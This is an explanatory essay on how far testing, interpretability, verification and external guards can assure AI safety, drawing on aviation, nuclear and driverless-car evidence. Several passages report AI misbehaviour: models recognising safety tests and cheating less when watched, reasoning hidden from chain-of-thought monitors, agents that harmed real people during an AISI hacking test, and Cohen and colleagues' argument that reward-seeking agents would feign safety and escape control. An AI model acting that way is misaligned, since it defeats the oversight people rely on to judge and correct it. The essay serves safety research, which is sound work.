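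With 93 per cent prior confidence in a system, a record without failures supports 95 per cent confidence that it will run without failure for ten times as much future use. With no prior opinion, the same record supports a confidence of only 1 in 11, or 9 per cent.

The bottom row is less encouraging, because for a long future the engineer needs almost as much confidence before testing as she hopes to have afterwards. This is workable for aircraft, where the rule is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the life of an aircraft type. It is much harder where a single failure would be intolerable. To be 99.9999 per cent sure that an AI system will not cause a disaster over a long period of use, a developer would need nearly that much confidence from the design alone.

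The theory is weakest in explaining where the prior confidence comes from. A developer might point to a method that has always worked before. If it has succeeded in all n attempts, and nobody had any earlier opinion of it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini. Justifying a 95 per cent chance would take 18 successes in a row, all on similar products. Rushby and colleagues offered their account as a hypothesis about why aircraft certification works, and proposed asking certifiers what numbers they would put into it.

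Aviation has some evidence to support prior confidence in its software. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident to a modern airliner has resulted from a failure to verify that software met its specification. Mistakes in the requirements have caused accidents, as with the 737 MAX. Engineers cannot yet follow the inner workings of machine learning in detail, and the paper finds that testing it from the outside delivers "very low confidence". A developer who relies on such testing therefore has little prior confidence for a failure-free record to build on.

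### Extending use in stages

Even with a tenfold multiplier, a billion hours of safe operation would require a hundred million hours of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an aircraft type doesn't need assurance for its whole life on its first day, so less testing is needed at the start. In the first year, the few aircraft in service might fly 100,000 hours in total. If engineers are 95 per cent confident in the design, 10,000 hours of testing can support those flights. If the year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours can support a million in the second year. At that pace, the fleet could fly a billion hours in its fifth year.

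The faster a fleet grows, the sooner its future use exceeds what its past record can support. Bishop and colleagues consider a case in which past use supports five times as much future use. If the fleet stays the same size, one year without failures supports five more years of use. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the first year supports only about the next year and a half.

Software companies can expand much faster than that. Suppose 10,000 people try a new AI model for a month without a serious failure, and the developer can justify the tenfold multiplier. The trial then supports a month of use by 100,000 people. If the developer instead releases the model to 100 million people at once, they will reach that amount of use in about 43 minutes.

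The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised staged deployment. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he rejects it when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when developers start with justified confidence in the design. He also objects that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the estimated risk is highest in the first year and that later customers benefit from evidence the first ones supplied. They reply that the practice is still ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start, and experience only lowers the estimate further.

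The reply is sound for an aircraft that has passed certification. It fails if a company releases a product to find out whether it is tolerably safe, because nobody has yet shown that the first stage is acceptable. It also does little to justify the risk to people who never chose to use the product but could be harmed if it fails.

If something goes wrong early on, the developer has to treat it as a warning. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults this way makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

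### Conditions for a valid test

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Testers must draw their cases at random from the situations the system will encounter, in proportion to how often each will occur. Haphazard testing does not achieve this. A program can also be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another who uses it differently.

A person or program must judge correctly whether the system passed each test. If the judge catches only half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many clean results to establish the same upper bound on the failure rate. If the judge tends to miss the same problems as the system, it may count all the dangerous failures as passes.

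Repeating much the same test a million times provides less evidence than a million independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, for an assessor who doubts whether the tests are independent, a long enough run without failures reduces confidence. Such a run is also what one would expect if the tests kept checking much the same thing.

Finally, past tests are a reliable guide to future failures only if the future is like the past. That can change as software accumulates errors in memory, developers issue updates, and attackers discover new weaknesses. Evidence from one setting can still provide some support in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example of a driverless vehicle that moves to an easier environment. With 200 clean test scenarios in the new setting, the assessor's confidence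 was 84 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old one raised it to about 90 per cent, close to the most that old evidence could contribute.

### A chatbot with a billion conversations a day

If a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million conversations, most people will never see one. But if it holds a billion conversations a day, it will give a thousand such answers daily. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks from everyday AI can become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale.

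A developer who tests 10,000 conversations and finds no failures can claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that could still mean up to 300,000 harmful answers daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million conversations without a failure, which is feasible because a developer can run many copies of the model at once. If each conversation lasts a minute, a thousand copies would finish in 50 hours.

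Judging the answers is harder. Butler and Finelli noted in 1993 that if a system receives inputs slowly in use but runs quickly in the laboratory, testers could, in theory, run enough tests to show very high reliability. They added that testers must still decide whether each output is right. One person would need more than fifty working years to read three million conversations at two minutes each. The developer will probably use another AI model to check the answers, and must then find out how often that model misses a harmful one.

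Suppose the developer wants no more than one harmful answer a day. The limit is then one in a billion conversations, and demonstrating it takes three billion conversations without a harmful answer, or three days of normal traffic. Demonstrating a limit of one harmful answer a year would take three years of such traffic, and a limit of one a century would take three centuries. So even a developer that could test at the full scale of public use would have to test for three times as long as the interval it wanted to guarantee between harmful answers.

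A developer who knows which conversations could be dangerous can run far fewer tests. If only one conversation in 100,000 touches on a subject where the chatbot could do serious harm, a random sample of three million would contain about 30 of them. The developer could instead test 30 such conversations directly and, if all were clean, claim a failure rate below one in ten for that group and below one in a million overall. But this works only if the other conversations are harmless, which the 30 tests don't check. It also assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of question. Once somebody publishes a trick for getting past the safeguards, thousands of others can copy it, and the old failure rate no longer applies.

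### When the safety argument may be wrong

Every method of going beyond the 3/n bound relies on an argument that could be wrong. By the formula from Ord and colleagues in the first section, an argument with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong cannot by itself show that a risk is far below 1 per cent. That also requires separate evidence that the risk would be small even if the argument failed.

Ord and colleagues applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They concluded that the risk was larger than the official estimates.

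Engineers have reached a similar result. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), consider an assessor who is 99 per cent confident that a system's chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per use, and certain that it is no worse than one in a thousand. The highest estimate consistent with those beliefs is

0.99 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.01 × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−5</sup>,

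ten thousand times the rate the argument claims. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, whereas halving the doubt would halve the estimate.

The one-in-a-thousand fallback may be optimistic. Bishop and colleagues recall that early space shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development and checking.

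Safe operation lowers the estimated risk only slowly. An assessor who starts out 80 per cent confident that the risk is at most one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free missions before she can believe it is even as low as one in 10,000. A second argument can lower the estimate sooner. In slides for a workshop, Strigini (2025) gives the example of 90 per cent confidence in a risk of one in ten million, with a risk of one in a hundred assumed if the main argument fails. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand. If separate facts showed that the risk was at most one in 10,000 even when the main argument failed, the overall risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

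British nuclear regulators dealt with the problem by limiting how reliable operators could claim their software was. Littlewood and Strigini cite a 1991 draft guide under which operators could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good their case. An operator who needed a lower failure rate for the plant had to achieve it with separate safety mechanisms.

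## Why advanced AI is hard to assure

Testing can show that a failure is fairly rare, but confidence that it is extremely rare has to come mostly from knowing how the system works. Engineers know a great deal about how flight software works and much less about how a frontier model does. Researchers give several other reasons why advanced AI is hard to assure, some of which apply to every trained network and others only to agents that can tell when they are being tested.

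### Trained, not designed

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, applies a simple function to the results, and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for each possible next word. Nobody chooses the weights. A training program starts with random ones and gradually adjusts billions of them, first so that the model predicts text better and then so that its answers earn higher ratings. The finished model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but no line of code contains a rule against it. Its developers can read every weight and still not know why it refuses, or which wording would make it comply.

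Bloomfield and Rushby treat this opacity as the main obstacle. Engineers can make a critical system dependable by keeping faults out of the design, catching errors before they do harm, or recovering after a failure. Aviation depends chiefly on keeping faults out, which requires understanding the design thoroughly. Developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that keeping faults out cannot be the main strategy for AI.

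Opacity also makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue in the think-tank report *We have no science of safe AI* that current training methods often suppress a dangerous ability without removing it. A model that has only learned to refuse looks the same from the outside as one that has lost the ability, until someone finds a prompt that brings the ability back.

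People rely on many things they do not understand, but their reasons for trusting drugs and pilots do not carry over to advanced AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, but they could draw on decades of use in human bodies, which hardly change. Developers replace AI models within months, too soon to build up a similar record. Passengers also trust pilots whose brains nobody can inspect. But pilots differ from one another, so one pilot's blind spot does not affect every flight, whereas every copy of a model has the same faults.

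The reply does work where the stakes are low. Nobody needs to understand how a film recommender works, because a few thousand trials can justify as much confidence in it as anyone wants.

### From test scores to behaviour in use

Other industries use theory to learn more from each test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with crash tests and drug doses. American regulators crash cars mainly at 35 miles per hour. By Newton's second law, a slower crash puts less force on the car, so one test covers all lower speeds. Doctors calculate some doses per kilogram of body weight, because pharmacologists have reason to think that weight affects how the body handles the drug. Doctors can therefore learn from a trial on some patients about others of similar weight.

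Stanovsky and colleagues argue that deep learning has no such theory, so nobody can work out from a model's behaviour on one set of questions what it will do with the next. They give the example of a toy with a built-in chatbot. A regulator wants to be sure that it refuses dangerous requests, and tests it with six:

| Request, shortened | Correct response | Contains "help" | Contains "bomb" |
|---|---|---|---|
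| Help me build a bomb | Refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Walk me through building a tent | Answer | No | No |
| Help me write a play about bomb building | Refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Brainstorm a school play with me | Answer | No | No |
| Help me with a recipe for explosive bomb cakes | Refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Suggest a chocolate cake recipe | Answer | No | No |

Suppose that in a safety test for chatbots, every harmful request contains the words "help" and "bomb", and no harmless request contains either. A chatbot that refuses only requests containing "help" will get full marks, yet it will answer a child who asks for "instructions for building a bomb". One that refuses only requests containing "bomb" will also get full marks, and it will answer questions about making fireworks. A longer test would expose both shortcuts, but a network with billions of weights can learn others that the testers have not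 thought of.

Real networks have done this. Stanovsky and colleagues cite models that answered "yes" to almost any question containing "Do you see a", and others that identified every sports photograph as tennis. They also cite a home assistant that suggested a ten-year-old touch a penny to a live plug.

They go too far in concluding that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour, because a random sample can indicate it without a theory of causes. Pollsters use such samples to predict elections without a theory of each voter's brain. Similarly, if the toy's maker draws 3,000 requests at random from those that children really make, and the toy handles all of them correctly, its failure rate for such requests is probably below one in a thousand, however the network works inside.

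Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark, so the final score partly reflects those adjustments. The researchers report that this happens even with hidden questions. Using fresh questions for each test reduces the problem, but a random sample still covers only the conditions it was drawn from. A theory lets engineers predict what will happen in new conditions, which AI developers mostly cannot do.

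Even a car maker's theory of crashes does not predict every failure. In 2012 an American insurers' institute began running crash tests in which only a quarter of the car's front hit the barrier. Eight of the first eleven models earned marginal or poor ratings, although all had done well in the institute's earlier frontal test. Engineers could trace the failures to structures that the new impact missed, and redesign those structures. AI developers who find a new kind of failure can retrain the model, but they usually cannot explain the failure well enough to know what else it affects.

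### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

For safety, how often a model gets easy problems wrong matters more than the hardest problems it can solve, which are what most benchmarks measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, measured these errors with 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

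The researchers tried each question they wrote on five models and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants that changed names or layout but not the task. They dropped a question if it was ambiguous or if fewer than three of four people could solve it. This left 136 families of four closely related questions.

They asked each of 18 models every question six times to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, sixteen correct answers in all. This measure is strict. If a model gets one question right in five of six attempts and the other three right every time, its single-try accuracy for the family is 23 out of 24, or 96 per cent. But the chance that four attempts drawn from the six at that one question are all correct is only one in three, so its consistency score is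 33 per cent.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Their consistency scores averaged 85.8 per cent and ranged from 80.5 to 92.4. Some smaller models did far worse. GPT-6 Luna was right 75 per cent of the time on a single try but scored 26 per cent for consistency.

Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, which testers can find easily. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and a tester who asks each question only once will miss many of these failures.

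These numbers also bear on Stanovsky and colleagues' argument about test scores. Each leading model did about as well on the variants as on the original questions, but failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three questions combined accounted for 11. A regulator could therefore trust a model's average score and still have little idea which request the model would get wrong next.

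In that family, models from different companies also tended to fail on the same question, much as separate teams of programmers make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. This is a problem for using one company's model to check another's.

Human intuition is a poor guide to which tasks are safe to hand over to AI. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped greatly with calculation but barely helped with pictures.

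The figures overstate everyday unreliability, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People also made mistakes. They answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly on a single try, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested whether they could answer correctly sixteen times in a row. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4 per cent for consistency, up from 83.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

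A model may already be more reliable than the person whose job it takes over, and for many uses that is a good enough reason to deploy it. But that level of reliability falls far short of a limit such as one failure in a million. A model that still gets one simple question in fifty wrong has to get much better before it is worth testing against that limit.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a lot of writing about how people test AI, and because artificial tasks often contain clues that they are tests.

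OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A failure rate estimated from tests applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only about 30 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its failure rate is one in ten instead of one in a thousand. If it recognises every test, the trials give no upper bound.

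The evidence about how models react to being tested is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or other obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for those that most often misjudged the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its score substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved the score in the opposite direction.

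A small experiment with a different model was less reassuring. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, and it did so in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added a line announcing a benchmark of "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The findings may be compatible with OpenAI's, since the added line revealed what the test was about.

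The two experiments show that a model's score can depend on what it believes about the test, and the tester may not know what it believes. Neither shows a model plotting to pass its safety tests. Hsu and Arnesen's approach of comparing tests with real use is a sensible answer, but the comparison is possible only after release, or at least after the developer has begun using the model internally.

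Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called reading it a promising way to spot an intention to misbehave, but warned that this might not last. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such oversight possible were already in decline by December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some had weakened faster than they expected.

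Advanced AI is hard to assure partly because models can work out more without writing it down, so their text reveals less of their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes.

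The trend may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to include as much information as possible about its eventual answer in its written reasoning. Because the method does not reward the model for satisfying any particular monitor, it does not teach the model which monitor to evade. The method made the model's behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks. Developers would still have to show that reasoning which predicts behaviour on benchmarks also warns of rare and serious misbehaviour.

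### Agents that nobody can test safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that testing will fail altogether for some future systems. Their co-authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. They are concerned with long-term planning agents, which choose between plans by how well each will serve a goal over a long period. The clearest case is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good results and the agent learns to act in ways that get more reward.

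Such an agent depends on people who can withhold the reward. If it is good enough at planning, it may find that it can get more reward by taking control of the process that delivers it and keeping people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it has a strong incentive to escape human control if it gets the opportunity.

To find out whether a particular agent would do so, testers can give it a real opportunity, in which case it might succeed, or a fake one, which is informative only if the agent believes it is real. A dangerous agent that recognises the test has good reason to behave well until somebody deploys it, so it gets the same result as a safe one. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy in a podcast interview that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that agents fall for fake opportunities, and all of them would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised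 the test. He and his co-authors therefore want governments to forbid building sufficiently capable long-term planners.

The argument depends on assumptions about the agent's goals and abilities, which Cohen listed in the interview when explaining an earlier paper. The agent has to form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, act rationally under uncertainty, and treat it as possible that tampering with its reward would benefit it. Experimenting with tampering must not set it back too much, and a workable way of taking control has to exist. Reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward in this sense. It may instead produce one with habits and preferences that happened to earn reward during training. Cohen also said in the interview that language models of the time got most of their ability from imitating human text, and that systems which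 only imitate people would be much safer. Developers have used more reinforcement learning since then.

Another weakness is that testers do not always have to choose between a real opportunity to misbehave and a fake one. They can offer small opportunities whose consequences they can contain, and study weaker models that do not yet recognise tests. They can also test whether the agent is able to escape at all, although an agent might hide its ability by failing on purpose. These tests can reveal that an agent is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that a more capable agent is safe, because that agent may be the first to distinguish a small opportunity from a decisive one.

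AISI has met a mild form of the dilemma in practice. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has, and this realism made the test informative but also dangerous. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI said it had paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened. Most testing resumed around the end of September. But the incident also counts against the bleakest reading of the argument, because the testers were able to stop a real failure and learn from it.

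A way of examining an agent that did not depend on how it chose to behave would escape the dilemma.

### Looking inside, and proving from outside

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. If their methods worked well enough, they would answer both the opacity argument and the untestability argument, because a developer could look for a plan to escape without giving the system a chance to carry it out.

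Interpretability research has produced some successes. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, partly by using interpretability tools. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. The same year, another group at Anthropic traced the steps by which a model reached particular answers. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and needed hours to understand the steps even for short prompts.

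The probe is a less resource-intensive tool, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in the network's internal numbers. The training method in *Monitorability Is Trainable* also made probes better at predicting unsafe behaviour. But a probe finds only what its makers trained it to find. It can prove that a model has a deceptive plan but cannot rule one out, because its makers may have trained it to find the wrong pattern. Janků and colleagues judge that interpretability, like tests and training from human feedback, is useful but cannot yet give strong assurance.

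Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has some property for every possible input, which would remove the need for a representative sample. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental networks designed to keep drones from colliding. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. Frontier models have billions of weights, and Stanovsky and colleagues argue that verification at that size is mathematically intractable.

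A larger obstacle is deciding what to prove. A rule such as "keep at least 150 metres from other aircraft" is easy to express in mathematics, but "do not help anyone make a weapon" is not, because the same chemistry may help a student or a poisoner, depending on facts outside the conversation.

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" try to include those outside facts. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, set out the approach in 2024. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would prove that the AI's actions stay within the specification, or prove an upper limit on the probability that they don't. The AI need not be transparent, because it could propose a plan with a proof for the verifier to check.

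Finding proofs has become much easier since 2024. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a machine-checked formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Software that can prove such things could probably prove a great deal about a power grid or a drone, but it does not supply the other two parts. A proof that a drug-design system releases no toxic compound is only as good as the world model's account of toxicity, and nobody has a world model that covers everything a general-purpose assistant might affect.

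Bloomfield and Rushby called these proposals speculative in 2025. The approach is most plausible for narrow systems in settings that engineers already model well, but the severe harms at issue come mainly from general-purpose systems. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI lists the ways it checks its models: tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. The company describes where each method falls short, and it lists no proofs.

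### Not yet, or never

These researchers claim that advanced AI cannot be assured yet, not that it never can be. Bloomfield and Rushby call the necessary understanding "currently infeasible". Stanovsky and colleagues limit their argument to "current paradigms". Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that regulators should relax the rules he proposes as the science improves. The case for requiring proof before release depends only on this weaker claim, because the requirement would keep a system off the market until a method of assuring it exists. Such a method could still take a long time to develop if models change faster than the methods for checking them. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

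Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues offered a proof in 2021 of the stronger claim that no program can reliably decide whether a superintelligence will harm people. If such a checker existed, it could correctly judge whether any program does harm. For any harmless program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if T eventually stops, so the checker could determine whether T stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

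The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every possible program. A regulator needs only a checker that rejects any program it cannot prove safe, and developers can write programs that are easy to check. No method can decide for all software whether it will ever divide by zero, but in 2003 a tool called Astrée proved that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, contained no error of that kind. The theorem does rule out letting developers build whatever they like and relying on a perfect inspector to separate safe systems from dangerous ones.

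Stanovsky and colleagues write that even checking whether a language model always begins a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, which is the closest their paper comes to an impossibility result. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly, and the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the network. But individual cases are not necessarily hard. Airlines and factories routinely solve large scheduling problems of this type because real cases have structure that the worst ones lack. Developers might train networks to have such structure, though nobody has done it at frontier scale. They could also avoid the capitalisation problem by using a few lines of ordinary code to capitalise the output.

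In a third result, Yotam Wolf and colleagues showed in 2023, using a simplified mathematical model, that if a chatbot has any chance at all of a certain bad behaviour, some prompt will make that behaviour likely, and longer prompts make it likelier. Training that reduces bad behaviour without eliminating it would therefore always leave some prompt that could bring it out. Consistent with this, people have found ways around the safeguards of one model after another. But the proof covers only the AI model itself, not a product that limits the length of prompts, checks the output separately or bans users who keep trying.

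The most persuasive argument that advanced AI can never be assured builds on the point by Ord and colleagues that a safety argument may itself be wrong. Better interpretability would make mistakes less likely, but it is hard to imagine any science of such complicated systems being wrong only once in a billion times. The same difficulty applies to every technology that could conceivably destroy humanity, and a regulator who demanded that level of reliability from the safety argument alone could approve none of them. Developers would also need other support, such as firm limits on what the model can reach.

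## Limiting what an unassured AI can do

Engineers often have to build with parts they cannot vouch for, such as commercial software whose maker keeps the code secret. They surround such parts with simpler components they understand well and then assure the whole system. The same method can make an AI usable before anyone can explain how it works, provided someone can specify what it must never do and build a reliable way to prevent that.

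### Guards around an untrusted part

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches to AI safety. Developers who follow the "trustworthiness" approach try to make the AI itself behave well, through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions, and then claim assurance for it. Those who follow the "dependability" approach trust the AI as little as they can and rely on guards, separate components that check its actions and override the dangerous ones. Most real designs fall between the two, depending on how much the engineers trust the AI to behave well.

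Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. The drone's top speed is 20 metres per second and it can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The drone travels another 10 metres if the guard takes half a second to react, and an error in the navigation system might add 5. The guard therefore takes over and lands the drone whenever it comes within 65 metres of the boundary at full speed.

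This guard needs no machine learning, so engineers can check its arithmetic, its navigation receiver and its link to the motors by conventional means. If they show that it fails at most once in every 100,000 times it has to act, the drone will escape on at most one flight in 100,000, even if the network steers for the boundary on every flight. An engineer who also believed that the network steers for the boundary on only one flight in 1,000 could claim one escape in 100 million flights. But that claim relies on the network behaving well, and it assumes that no single event, such as the jamming of a navigation signal, can both mislead the network and disable the guard.

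A guard protects only against the hazard it was built for, so this one will not stop the drone from hitting someone inside the permitted airspace.

Guards can also be crude, so engineers often put a gentler layer in front of them. Nuclear plants have an ordinary control system, a second system that nudges the plant back when it leaves its normal range, and a shutdown system that engineers assure to the highest standard. The second system adds little to the formal proof of safety, but it makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer. Designers can sometimes change the task to suit the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle bus with its own track has much less need of sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

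### Guards that have to recognise objects

On an ordinary street, a car's guard has to locate pedestrians, and no conventional software can reliably find them in a camera image. If the guard uses the same AI perception as the rest of the car, it will miss the same pedestrians.

A simple radar can trigger emergency braking without any AI, but it covers only some accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions and not at all with side-on collisions at junctions. A more sensitive system would also brake for harmless objects, and operators are tempted to switch off a system that raises too many false alarms.

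In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. The car had come from the factory with its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

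Another option is to add a second AI perception system with different sensors and training. That probably makes the car safer, but like separately written versions of a program, the two systems may fail on the same difficult cases.

Rare situations are also numerous. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised staged deployment. In it, two systems each fail dangerously once in a million uses. The first has 100 faults, each occurring once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 faults, each occurring once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, the developers of the first will have seen practically all its faults, while the developers of the second will have seen about 1 per cent.

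### No definition of a wrong answer

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to limit, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on facts unavailable to the guard. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a request to rewrite some text may come from a foreign student improving her English or a cheat disguising a stolen essay.

Developers screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, but these are usually neural networks too. Bloomfield and Rushby expect external checks to provide modest assurance at best. They expect less from restrictions trained into the model itself, because these restrictions depend on the same understanding of the situation as the answer they are supposed to check.

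A company can limit an AI more tightly when its product has only one purpose. A medical advice service has no reason to send its AI questions about chemical weapons, so its designers can block them. Some outputs are also easy to check, however the AI produced them. A conventional program can confirm that a timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at the same time, or that a mathematical proof is valid.

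Designers can also restrict what an AI agent can do, whatever it writes. If a bank caps each agent's payments at £100 a day, it knows that it can lose at most £100 a day per agent through those payments, even if it does not understand how the agent works. Because the cap makes each failure less severe, the bank can tolerate more failures. But the cap does not limit the harm from an agent that gives a customer dangerous advice or writes faulty code that somebody later installs.

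### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the largest test so far of AI that makes life-and-death decisions without full assurance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American road traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

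If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are easier to measure because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars were no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

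A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on an engineers' mailing list objects that the calculation leaves out the confidence developers already have from other precautions.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

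| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from reports it must file with the federal government, and human crashes from police records. It leaves out motorways, counts crashes regardless of fault, and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. For the last row, it also assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

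The comparison has gaps. Waymo's cities get little snow, and its data do not account for the time of day. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober, careful person.

An independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), supports the main result. The researchers read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent, close to Waymo's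 own figure. Results varied between cities, from 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

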